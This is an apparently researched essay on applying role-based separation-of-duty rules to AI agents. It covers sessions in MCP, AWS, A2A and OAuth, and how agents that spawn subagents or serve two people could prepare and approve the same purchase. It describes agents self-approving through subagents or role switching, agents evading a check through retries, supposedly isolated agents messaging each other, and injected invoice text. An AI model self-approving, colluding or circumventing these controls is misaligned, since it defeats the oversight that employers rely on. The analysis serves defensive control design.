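Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In a regression that controlled for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often in the HuggingFace data and 2 points more often in the Helm data. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A department that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

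These figures cannot replace the 5 per cent in the calculation above, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They matter most when a system compares two agents' answers, such as the price each read from an invoice. Identical errors would pass this check because they would produce no mismatch for somebody to investigate.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to office work. They had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They counted a model's difference from the human rating as its error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' own mistakes overlap, because if a human rating was eccentric, every model that gave a sensible rating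 would appear to be wrong in the same direction.

Their test of models as judges is the nearest equivalent to an approving agent. They used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family as the judge. An approving agent that can look up the original quotation has an advantage over these judges, which could check only against their own answers.

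Other studies found similar overlaps. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent would have picked the most common one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent across the questions. Some of the 160 questions may have had a faulty answer key, in which case the models were agreeing on the right answer.

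A more recent benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but they would have lowered it less if their wrong answers had varied more.

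People share misconceptions too, and none of these figures includes a human comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. None of these studies tested pairs of agents and pairs of clerks on the same purchase orders, so the size of the difference in a purchasing department is unknown.

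The department can run a version of that test itself. Kim and colleagues advise anyone using one model to judge another to calibrate that pair's results against known correct answers. The department could collect orders with known faults, have `order_agent` process them, and count how many of the faults it misses are also missed by `approval_agent`. It should repeat the test when either model changes.

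This would measure shared mistakes but not dishonesty. Two employees have separate salaries and reputations, and the fear that a colleague will report them discourages fraud. It is unclear what would discourage fraud between two agents, even ones with different owners. A company also cannot assume that the agents will work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages with one another.

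A company could require a person to approve every order an agent places. This puts someone with her own interests back into the process, provided she reads the orders. NIST warns that people who receive too many permission requests begin to click "allow" by reflex, and South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. Chloe would be tempted to do the same if she had hundreds of orders to review. The department could send her only the expensive ones, but then it would need to look for large purchases that an agent had split into small orders.

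## What counts as a session for an AI agent?

Once a company has decided whose roles count, its accounting system still needs a session to pass to `CheckAccess` before the agent can post a payment. People who build agents use "session" to mean a conversation, a login, a connection to a tool server or a run of a job. The choice matters because a dynamic separation of duty rule counts only the roles active within a single session. If a company chooses something that lasts only an hour, two conflicting roles will rarely be active in the same session.

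### What the standard requires

Clauses 5.1 and 6.1 give a session five properties that a dynamic rule depends on:

- It has exactly one owner. `session_users(s)` returns a single user, and no function transfers a session to someone else.
- It has a list of active roles, which the review function `SessionRoles` returns.
- It starts with `CreateSession` and ends with `DeleteSession`.
- A role can enter the list only through `CreateSession` or `AddActiveRole`, which check it first.
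- `CheckAccess` decides every request against the session's active roles.

The underlying system generates the session's identifier, so a user cannot choose one. `DeleteSession` requires the name of the session's owner and erases both the identifier and the active role set. None of these functions takes a time as an argument, so a session could last for a minute or a year. ANSI mentions that a session may "terminate normally" but does not define a normal ending. Office workers usually log out when they go home, but an agent has no working day to mark the end of its session.

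The standard does not tie a session to a particular task or computer. Clause 5.1 associates each user with one or more sessions, although `AddUser` creates a user with none. Allowing a user to have no sessions suits an agent better, because its account may go unused for weeks between jobs.

### Conversations and processes

A language model works from its context, the text it receives with each request, which includes its instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. The resulting conversation isn't a session in the standard's sense, though it looks like one to the person typing. Several people may write in it, and it has no list of active roles that another system could check. An instruction such as "you are now the Payer" may change which tool calls the model makes, but it doesn't change what the accounting system permits. That system normally receives only the tool call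 and a credential, so it can't use a role named in the conversation to decide access.

A running process is a better candidate for a session. The operating system starts it under one account, ends it, and checks its access to local files. Clause 6.1.2 allows a product to represent active roles as groups, which many operating systems already use to control access. On a single computer, a process could therefore come close to what the standard means by a session. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, also has clear boundaries.

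The department's purchase orders are on another system, though. That system receives the agent's credential, and one process may hold several credentials with different roles. A job may also continue after its process ends. If the agent's program crashes and restarts on another machine, it runs as a new process, but the agent is still working through the same invoices.

### Sessions in the Model Context Protocol

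The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The department could put its accounting functions behind an MCP server, and the agent's software would call them as a client. The protocol had its own sessions until July 2026.

Under the November 2025 revision, a client began with an `initialize` message that gave its name, protocol version and capabilities. The server could answer with a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) describes the opening exchange as mandatory but the session ID as optional, so some servers may never have had sessions. The capabilities were technical features that the software supported, unrelated to business roles.

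The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance for that revision prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication. Otherwise, an attacker who stole or guessed a session ID could send requests as the real client. The attacker could also use the ID to put a malicious event in a queue shared by several servers. One of them would then deliver the event to the real client, whose model might act on it. Servers that implemented authorization had to verify every incoming request. The guidance also recommended storing session data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from a verified token, so the token established who owned the session.

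The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. The changelog lists the end of the session ID and the opening exchange as the leading changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and client capabilities. The revision removed sessions because each one tied a client to the server instance that had issued its ID, so an operator with many instances had to route each client back to the right one and keep a shared store of sessions. According to the release candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any instance can now answer any request.

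A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a `basket_id`, and have the model pass it back as an ordinary argument. The handle identifies the stored state but doesn't prove who is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires servers not to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends tying each handle to a user and rejecting it from anyone else.

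A developer could use a handle to build the session that the protocol lacks. The accounting server would offer a tool called `create_session`, store an owner and an active role set under the handle it returned, and check every later call against them. All five properties would then depend on the accounting server's own code. The model would also receive the handle and could pass it to another agent. The release candidate post presents this ability to hand work between steps as an advantage, but for a session as the standard defines it, passing the handle would be a risk unless the server checked the caller each time.

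### Access tokens and AWS role sessions

Unlike an MCP session, an access token can list what its bearer may do. OAuth tokens do this with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. The 2025 Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with a small set of scopes and requesting more when the agent first attempts a privileged operation. Requesting another scope resembles calling `AddActiveRole`. The server that issues tokens would be a natural place to refuse a conflicting scope, but the guidance does not include this check.

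A role session in Amazon Web Services (AWS) is closer to the standard's session. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity that has permissions but no password of its own. A trust policy attached to the role specifies who may use it. The agent calls `AssumeRole`, and if AWS allows the call, it returns temporary credentials for a role session. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, AWS evaluates permissions at every request, as `CheckAccess` does, rather than fixing them when the session starts.

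An AWS role session has only one role. According to AWS's *Switch from a user to an IAM role (console)*, the permissions of a user and her roles are not combined. If Ana switches to an Approver role, she gives up her own permissions until she switches back. In the standard's notation, `session_roles(s)` would always have exactly one member. Li, Byun and Bertino wanted the standard to accept this arrangement, under which no single session could violate a dynamic rule with `n = 2`.

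However, an agent can have several role sessions at once. `AssumeRole` returns new credentials without cancelling the ones used to make the call. An agent whose own identity may assume both roles can get credentials for each, then create an order with one set and approve it with the other. People can do much the same in a browser, where AWS allows up to five identities to be signed in at once, so Ana's two windows would work here too.

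A company can give a session fewer permissions than its role. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the caller may attach a session policy, and the session then has only the permissions that both the policy and the role allow. A Payer role might permit reading invoices and posting payments, while a session for checking invoices permits only reading. Sessions in the standard cannot be limited this way, because activating a role makes all of its permissions available.

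A session's length depends on how it starts. The limits below come from the AWS pages on roles and switching roles, and from AWS's *Methods to assume a role*.

| How the role session starts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| `AssumeRole`, with a user's own credentials | 1 hour by default. The caller can ask for anything from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours |
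| `AssumeRole`, with another role's credentials | At most 1 hour |
| Switching roles in the web console | The role's maximum or the time left in the user's login, whichever is shorter |
| A role attached to a program on EC2, AWS's rented servers | AWS renews the credentials automatically, and the role's maximum does not apply |

AWS calls the arrangement in the second row role chaining. A user assumes RoleA, then uses RoleA's temporary credentials to assume RoleB. A request for a RoleB session longer than an hour fails, whatever maximum the administrator has set for RoleB. GitLab, which makes software for developers, ran into this limit with automated jobs. Its *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes how, under one configuration, jobs with timeouts of more than an hour could not upload their files. GitLab fixed this by requesting no more than an hour, which made the session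 shorter than the job.

`AssumeRole` checks whether a caller may take on a role, but the documented procedure doesn't compare that role with others the caller is using. With role chaining, an agent can move directly from the Requester role to the Approver role if the Approver role's trust policy includes the Requester role. An administrator can remove that link, but this achieves little if the agent's original identity may assume both roles. In the web console, AWS always uses the original credentials to authorize a switch, even if the user is already in another role. The simplest way to keep the two roles apart is to let the agent's identity assume only one of them, which is in effect a static rule.

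A session's owner can also be unclear, because the program that obtains a role's credentials can pass them to someone else. To keep track of who is responsible, a company can require a source identity, such as a user name, when someone assumes the role. AWS then includes that value in every request made with the role and carries it through any chain of roles, and nobody can change it once it is set.

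AWS sessions normally last until they expire. An administrator can end them early, but the method in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* attaches a deny policy to the role, which affects everyone who assumed the role before a chosen time. The RBAC standard's `DeleteSession` ends only one session.

### Tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

The remaining candidate for a session is the job itself. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another in units called tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a task has an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and artifacts, which are the results it produces. The server generates the task ID, much as the underlying system generates a session identifier in the standard.

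A task has a clear beginning and end. In A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent processes a task until it is completed, cancelled, rejected or failed, or until it has to pause. The task can pause for more input or, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, for someone to authenticate. A pause would be a convenient time to check whether a newly requested role conflicts with an active one, but the task has no field for active roles.

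The task also has an identifiable caller. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that version 1.0 lets an authenticated caller see only the tasks within that caller's scope. The Model Context Protocol project instead dropped the task-listing command from its extension for long-running tasks because, without sessions, it could not safely limit the list to the right client. Both protocols need authentication to identify a task's owner, since the task ID alone is not enough.

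In A2A, a finished task cannot restart. If the department asks the agent to correct a completed batch of invoices, the correction becomes a new task with the same context ID. A company that treated each task ID as a session would therefore start every correction with a new active role set. The context ID would cover the original task and its corrections, but it may also group unrelated questions and has no clear end.

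| Candidate | Does it have one owner? | Does it list active roles? | Does it have a clear start and end? | Does it check each added role? | Does it decide every access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Not necessarily | No | No | No | No |
| Process or sandbox | Usually one account | Only if groups represent roles | Yes | Only within the operating system | Only on its own computer |
| MCP session, before July 2026 | Only if the server ties it to a user | No | Only if the server issues an ID | No | No |
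| AWS role session | Yes, if the company requires a source identity | Yes, always one role | Yes, though it usually ends by expiring | Yes, but not against other sessions | Yes, within AWS |
| A2A task | Usually the authenticated caller | No | Yes | No | No |

The AWS role session has the most of the standard's properties, but it can last for much less time than the work. The A2A task lasts about as long as the work but has no roles. To use a task as the session, a company would have to add an active role set and make every system the agent calls enforce it.

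### A three-day job with one-hour tokens

Suppose `invoice_agent` spends three days clearing old invoices. It holds the Payer role, and the Receiver role so it can record deliveries when it finds a missing delivery note in the mailbox. The administrator has run `CreateDsdSet(receipt_payment, {Receiver, Payer}, 2)` to keep the two roles from being active together. Each access token carries one role and lasts an hour.

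If the agent works around the clock and replaces each one-hour token as it expires, the job uses 72 tokens, or slightly more if the agent renews them a few minutes early. Some real jobs are longer. Jarred Sumner's 2026 account of porting Bun, his JavaScript runtime, covers 11 days, which would take 264 tokens.

The department can treat either each token or the whole job as a session. The choice makes a difference when the agent handles invoice 311, whose delivery nobody has recorded.

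| Time | What the agent does | If each token is a session | If the job is a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Requests a Receiver token | Accepted | Accepted |
| 5:20 | Records the delivery for invoice 311 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5:30 | Requests a Payer token | Accepted, because the new session has one role | Refused, because the job would have two |
| 6:00 | Lets the Receiver token expire | That session ends | The job drops Receiver |
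| 6:01 | Requests another Payer token | Accepted | Accepted |
| 6:05 | Pays invoice 311 | Allowed | Allowed |

If each token counts as a session, the dynamic rule can refuse only a token that carries both roles. It checks each hour-long token separately, even when two overlap, so from 5:30 to 6:00 the agent can record deliveries and pay for them without switching roles.

Treating the job as the session closes that half-hour gap, because the rule then covers all three days and applies to every overlap between the agent's roles. But the rule still forbids only having both roles active at once, so at 6:05 the agent pays an invoice whose delivery it recorded itself. Ana did the same with her laptops in a single session. To refuse the payment, the accounting system would need a history like the one Chadwick and colleagues proposed. It would have to keep that history for each invoice, because someone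 might pay the invoice in a different job a month later.

If a session covers a whole job, some program has to keep the job's set of active roles and check it before issuing a token. The standard assumes that this program already exists. The program must treat Receiver as active until the Receiver token expires, because the token may still work after the agent drops the role. It must also recognise when a token request is a renewal. `AddActiveRole` fails if the role is already active, so a careless developer could either block the agent from renewing its Payer token or record each renewal as a new session.

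On AWS, the department could put a small program between the agent and `AssumeRole`. The program would keep the list of roles for each job and tag each role session with the job's ID. AWS can pass these tags along a chain of roles, so later sessions would carry the same ID. The agent must not be able to call `AssumeRole` directly, or it could bypass the program's check. Automatic credential renewal on AWS's computing services would not be enough, because a program has to assume the role again to pass session tags.

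Somebody also has to decide where a job begins and ends. If the agent can start new jobs on its own, it can record deliveries in one job and make payments in another, with both roles active at once. Ahn and Sandhu's user-based rule would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from paying one department's invoices while recording another department's deliveries. A company that wants to allow such parallel work should have the scheduling system or a member of staff define each job, so that the agent cannot split a job to avoid the rule.

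A job-wide session with conflicting roles active can also delay a new dynamic rule for days. If each session lasts only as long as its token, the administrator waits an hour at most.

Short-lived tokens also support least privilege better. A role that the agent needs for ten minutes will expire within the hour, even if the agent fails to drop it. The department can keep this benefit while defining the session by the job, if each role stays active only while the agent has a valid token for it.

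### What the agent remembers afterwards

`DeleteSession` removes a session's roles, but the user keeps what they learned. After Ana logs out as a Requester, she still knows which supplier she chose and why, and the standard could not realistically require her to forget. But an agent's knowledge usually passes from one session to the next as stored text, so a company can decide what to keep.

A language model does not ordinarily retain earlier requests, so the program around it resends whatever text the model needs. When a long job produces more text than the model can process at once, the program may replace older messages with a summary. The agent may also save notes to a file or database for later jobs. If a job stops partway, the program can reload the stored history and resume with new credentials.

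Conversation records can outlive a task. An A2A library from Pydantic stores tasks separately from conversation context, which it keeps in a format suited to the agent. When a follow-up task arrives with the same context ID, the agent can use that ID to find the earlier conversation. The new task has its own ID, but the model may start it with information from the previous task.

An agent's saved text can weaken a check even if its roles never overlap. Suppose that at 5:20 the agent accepts a forged delivery note for invoice 311, records the delivery and saves the message "311 delivered, ready to pay". At 6:05 it reads that message and posts the payment without opening the delivery note again. The Payer step was a chance to notice the forgery, but the agent treated its earlier conclusion as evidence. A summary could make this worse by shortening "delivery note found, quantity unclear" to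 "delivered", so the model would not see the doubt before it pays.

The department could start every Payer session without saved notes and give the agent only the original documents. This would cost more because the agent would have to reread them, and the agent might lose useful knowledge, such as which suppliers often send duplicate invoices. Even without notes to mislead it, the same model might repeat a mistake. If another company runs the agent, the department may not be able to confirm that it started without saved notes. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees the task's state but not the agent's memory.

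Saved handles raise a similar problem. Suppose the agent opens a draft delivery record as Receiver and saves its handle in its notes. An hour later, it passes the handle back to the accounting server while acting as Payer. If the server follows the Model Context Protocol guidance, it checks that the handle belongs to the caller. The check succeeds because `invoice_agent` is the same user in both roles. Unless the server also checks the active role, the agent can edit the delivery record while making the payment.

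## Do activation checks hold when an agent spawns subtasks or serves several people?

A dynamic rule applies to one session at a time. That is enough when one agent does one job for one person, but the department's agent starts subagents and takes instructions from several staff members. Either practice can spread a purchase across several sessions, none of which has two conflicting roles active.

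### Starting a subagent

Suppose `purchasing_agent` holds the Requester and Approver roles, and the `order_approval` rule prevents it from having both active in one session. The agent opens session `s1` as a Requester, creates an order for 40 monitors and starts a subagent to review and approve the order. The standard has no function for starting a subagent, so the developer has to choose which session the subagent uses.

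| Design | Call that would make the subagent an Approver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared session | `AddActiveRole(purchasing_agent, s1, Approver)` | Refused, because `s1` would have both roles |
| New session, same owner | `CreateSession(purchasing_agent, {Approver}, s2)` | Accepted, because `s2` has one role |
| New session, own identity | `CreateSession(review_subagent, {Approver}, s2)` | Accepted, because `s2` has one role |

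Sharing the session preserves the dynamic check, but it gives every subagent all the active roles. A subagent meant only to search the mailbox for delivery notes could also create purchase orders, because `CheckAccess` returns true for any call made with `s1` that the session's active roles permit. A forged email that misled this subagent could lead to a real order. Role changes also apply to the whole session, so if one subagent drops Requester to activate Approver, the parent's next attempt to create an order will fail.

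If each subagent gets a new session, the developer can give the mailbox subagent no purchasing role. But the dynamic rule then no longer compares the parent's roles with the child's, as with Ana's two windows. Ahn and Sandhu's user-based rule would still catch the conflict if both sessions belonged to `purchasing_agent`.

Giving the subagent its own identity defeats the user-based rule as well, since the two sessions then have different owners. It even satisfies a static rule if the parent holds only Requester and the subagent only Approver. Setting up the subagent this way requires the administrative commands `AddUser` and `AssignUser`, and an agent that could run them freely could create an Approver at any time. An administrator could instead set up a pool of subagent accounts with fixed roles, but the agent might still pick an Approver from the pool to check its own order.

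If an agent that prepares transactions starts the agent that validates them and writes its instructions, the log will show two agents although the first directed both steps. This arrangement can look like good practice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework recommends multi-agent designs at compliance boundaries, citing financial services where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also warns that separation becomes self-approval where agents can approve one another.

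### Narrowing each subagent's powers

A common recommendation is to narrow authority at each delegation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises giving downstream agents task-specific permissions instead of letting them inherit broad authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives each delegated agent a strict subset of its delegator's capabilities. In its example, a subagent that analyses a document can read the document but cannot write to the user's mailbox, even if an attacker fully controls the subagent.

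Narrowing deals with the mailbox subagent, but whether it also keeps Requester and Approver apart depends on what the parent may pass on. If a parent can pass on permissions from any role it holds, `purchasing_agent` can still start an Approver while working as a Requester. A stricter system would let it pass on only permissions from roles active at that moment. That blocks the monitor example, but the agent can get round it by changing roles between subagents:

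| Step | Parent's active role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requester | The parent starts subagent A, which can create orders |
| 2 | Approver | The parent drops Requester and activates Approver |
| 3 | Approver | The parent starts subagent B, which can approve orders |

Neither subagent received more permissions than its parent had at the time, yet A and B together can now create and approve the same order. Limiting the length of the delegation chain, an option in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), doesn't prevent this either, because both subagents are only one step from the parent.

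### Counting roles across the whole task

The natural repair is to count the roles active anywhere in the task. Let `tree(k)` be all the open sessions that belong to task `k`: the session that began it, the sessions of its subagents, the sessions of their subagents and so on. The rule becomes:

`for every (rs, n) in DSD and every task k: |(⋃ session_roles(s), over all s in tree(k)) ∩ rs| < n`

This session-tree rule is an extension to the standard. It counts each role once, so ten subagents could all be Requesters at the same time, but none could become an Approver until all ten had dropped the Requester role.

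To apply the rule, a developer would have to record which task each session belongs to and add the test to `CreateSession` and `AddActiveRole`. The software that starts subagents, not the model, should supply the task's ID. Each session also needs to store that ID directly, because a session that stored only a link to its parent's session would lose its connection to the task when the parent's session ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes subagents that continue to run unnoticed after their supervisor agent is terminated. If the rule relied on parent links, such a subagent would look like the start of a separate task.

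The system must also check requests one at a time. If two subagents request Requester and Approver at the same instant, and the system tests both requests before it records either, each role will appear to be the only one active and both requests will succeed. Checking requests one at a time is harder when subagents run on many machines. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists state coordination and revocation rules as the key dependencies of mechanisms that use sessions and delegation graphs.

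| Situation within one task | Session-tree rule | Is that the right result? |
|---|---|---|
| A Requester parent starts an Approver to check its order | Refused | Yes |
| Two subagents try to create and approve the same order together | Refused | Yes |
| One subagent orders paper while another tries to approve an unrelated order | Refused | No, because the purchases are separate |
| A Requester subagent creates an order and finishes, then an Approver subagent approves it | Accepted | No, because the same task did both |

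The rule becomes more restrictive as tasks grow. If the department gives its agent the single task "run purchasing this week", one idle Requester can block every approval. A subagent that creates an order and waits for approval with its role still active will wait forever, because no Approver can start. Having subagents drop their roles while they wait would prevent this deadlock, but it produces the sequence in the last row, which the rule does not catch.

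An agent could find this sequence without intending to evade anything. Developers often build retries into agents. If an agent asks for an Approver and gets an error because a Requester is active, it can let the Requester finish and then retry successfully.

A stricter version would count every role the task has activated since it began, including roles it has dropped. A task that had once used Requester could never use Approver. Running subtasks one after another would no longer get around the check, but the paper order would block the unrelated approval for the rest of the week, even after the ordering subagent had finished.

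### A published proposal that keeps a history

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system with similar logic, the Agentic Principal Chain. A gateway between the agents and their tools keeps a history for each session. In this system, a session covers the whole chain, from the person who set the task to the last subagent. An administrator lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in the same session, such as reading a confidential document and sending a message outside the company. The gateway refuses any request that would complete a forbidden pair.

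The department could list creating an order and approving it as a forbidden pair. Once `purchasing_agent` had created the monitor order, none of its subagents could approve it, whether they ran at the same time or one after another. When an agent delegates work, the list of forbidden pairs can grow but not shrink, so a subagent cannot remove a restriction. The history is also kept outside the model, so nothing the model writes can reset it.

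Muruaga's pairs serve the purpose of separation of duty better than role counts do, because adding a permission to the wrong role cannot bypass them. However, a pair contains no order number, so an agent that created order 417 could not approve order 418, which Ben had created, in the same session. Chadwick and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a similar restriction to each order separately.

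The restriction also has an exception. It does not apply if whoever starts the session declares a purpose that expressly permits both actions in a pair. This suits data protection, where an employee may really want to email a confidential document. It suits purchasing less well, because if Ana could declare the purpose of her own purchasing task, she could switch off the rule meant to restrain her. The department would have to let somebody else approve these declarations. Muruaga also supports ordered sequences of actions, intended for attacks with three or more steps, and a declaration cannot override these sequences.

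Muruaga proves that the system prevents every forbidden outcome if the list includes at least one necessary pair for each outcome, the list does not change during the session, and the gateway processes requests one at a time. The first condition is the hardest to guarantee. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 data-theft cases, the complete list blocked every theft. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 per cent succeeded.

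Another test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack. Muruaga inserted the benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The system also gave the expected answer in all 99 separate scenarios with delegation chains of two to eight steps.

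These restrictions also stopped legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied everything that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals. In banking, the closest of the four settings to purchasing, completion fell from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent with denial and to 58.8 per cent with simulated approval. The figures reflect all the gateway's checks together, so they do not show how much a single pair for orders and approvals would reduce completion. Muruaga tested theft, deletion and tampering, but not self-approval.

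The proof also assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. If the department's agent can start a second session for approvals, the gateway will start a new history that doesn't include the order. The same gap appears when the agent serves two people, even if no one is trying to evade the rule.

### One agent, two people

Suppose Ben is now an Approver, Ana is still a Requester, and the static `own_orders` rule is in force. Some purchases, such as software renewals, begin with the supplier's invoice. A Requester submits the invoice and an Approver approves it. Ana and Ben both use `shared_agent`, which has no roles of its own and uses the roles of the person it is serving.

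The ANSI standard gives each session a single owner, so Ben cannot add his Approver role to Ana's session. The agent therefore works in two sessions.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CreateSession(Ana, {Requester}, s1)` | Accepted |
| 2 | `CreateSession(Ben, {Approver}, s2)` | Accepted |
| 3 | `CheckAccess(s1, submit, invoice)` | True, and the agent submits invoice 640 for Ana |
| 4 | `CheckAccess(s2, approve, invoice)` | True, and the agent approves invoice 640 for Ben |

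The same agent has prepared and approved the invoice, but none of the rules so far detects it, including the ones that go beyond the standard:

| Rule | What it compares | Why it finds no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Static rule | The roles each user holds | Ana and Ben hold one each |
| Dynamic rule | The active roles in each session | Each session has one |
| User-based dynamic rule | The active roles in all of a user's sessions | Ana and Ben have one each |
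| Session-tree rule | The active roles in each task | Ana and Ben set separate tasks |
| Rule for common owners | The roles of everything one person controls | The agent has no roles to count |
| History of each invoice by user | Who carried out each step | Ana submitted it and Ben approved it |

If Ben reads invoice 640 and tells the agent to approve it, there is no conflict, because two people have considered the purchase and the agent only carries out Ben's decision. A standing instruction such as "approve any renewal that looks normal" is dangerous because the agent then judges an invoice that it prepared itself. If it misread the price for Ana, it may well misread it for Ben, and a dishonest supplier could hide text in the invoice that influences both steps.

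If the agent has its own identity and roles, the static rule can detect that the same agent is acting for both Ana and Ben, because `shared_agent` can be a Requester or an Approver but not both. If the access check uses only the roles that the agent and the person both hold, a Requester agent can submit invoices for Ana but can do nothing for Ben.

Ben would need a different agent, and the department would lose some of the convenience of sharing one. Giving `shared_agent` both roles and relying on a dynamic rule would not be safe, because the agent could use each role in a different session.

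*Overlaying Governance* also includes group delegation, which is valid only if a minimum number of the group's members authorise it, such as two out of three. The department could require both Ana and Ben to authorise the agent's work on invoice 640. This would restore a second person's judgement if each authorisation applied to a specific invoice. If both had authorised the agent to handle renewals in general, it could still prepare and approve invoices that neither had seen.

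Sharing also complicates the removal of access. If Ana leaves the company, the department should end the agent's authority to act for her without interrupting its work for Ben. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that removes individual links in a delegation graph. Access to a shared agent continues while at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. As the survey describes it, this rule tests whether a path exists, so it would not detect conflicting roles on Ana's and Ben's paths.

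### What OAuth records about delegation

To link these sessions, a system needs a reliable record of which agent acted for which person. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a specification from January 2020, provides part of one. The agent sends the token server a token for Ana and can send another that identifies itself. It gets back a new token with Ana in `sub` and the agent in `act`, the actor claim. If a subagent later takes over, the server can place the earlier actor inside the new one:

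`{"sub": "Ana", "act": {"sub": "review_subagent", "act": {"sub": "purchasing_agent"}}}`

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, `review_subagent`, and the inner one identifies the earlier actor, `purchasing_agent`. The specification requires systems to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. An auditor could use the inner `act` to connect the subagent to its parent, but a dynamic check that did so would go beyond the specification.

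Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, are meant to make the chain more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and validating a delegation path over successive token exchanges, because token exchange has no common rules for doing so. Some of these profiles disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor, which protects privacy but would presumably hide a common parent from the accounting system. A related draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), defines when a system may treat nested actors as authoritative.

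Different kinds of token may also represent the same agent differently. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across access tokens, transaction tokens and another type of OAuth grant. A check that compared actors between two systems would need a way to match different representations of the same agent.

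### Transaction tokens

A transaction token carries information about a request as the request passes between internal services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is a draft, now at version 11, dated July 30, 2026. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on it but has not yet sent it for final approval. Each token has a transaction ID in `txn`, the person or program responsible in `sub`, the service that requested the token in `req_wl`, and the permitted purpose in `scope`. A token lasts for minutes or less and is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems with common security policies.

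When a service asks for a replacement token, the token server must keep the same `txn` and `sub`, and it cannot expand the permitted actions. A subagent with a token for creating orders therefore could not exchange it for one that also permits approving them. But if the original token permitted both, the server could issue one subagent a token for creating orders and a second subagent a token for approving them. Narrowing a subagent's powers has the same weakness.

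*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds fields for chains of agents. It is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted, and its second revision is dated May 22, 2026. The `sub` and `act` fields stay fixed throughout a transaction. A new field, `current_actor`, changes when another agent takes over, while `originator` always identifies the agent that started the chain. The `hop_count` field records how many agents have been involved, so the token server can reject chains that are too long.

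The draft doesn't include a full path of agent identifiers, although a company may add one. It requires the token server to add each new service to `req_wl`, separated by a comma, and attributes this format to the main transaction token draft. But version 11 of the main draft requires the server to maintain the chain without specifying how. A developer who needs the complete chain should therefore agree on a format with the other services instead of assuming they all use commas. If an agent passes on its token without requesting a replacement, `current_actor` and `hop_count` will also be out of date.

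### Could a dynamic check use these records?

The fields differ in which sessions they can connect:

| Field | A parent and its subagent in one transaction | One three-day job | Ana's and Ben's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `txn` | Same | Normally changes with each new transaction | Different |
| `sub` | Same | Same, if the job is always for one person | Different |
| `act` | Same | Same, if one agent obtains all the access tokens | Same, if both access tokens include it |
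| `current_actor` | Different, once the subagent obtains a replacement | May change | Same, unless a subagent takes over |

The transaction ID works well for a subagent that finishes within a few minutes. For a longer job, the department could add its own task ID to `tctx`, a field for details that stay fixed throughout a transaction, and reuse that ID in every new transaction for the job. The session-tree rule could then group tokens by task ID. The token server would have to take the task ID from a trusted job record.

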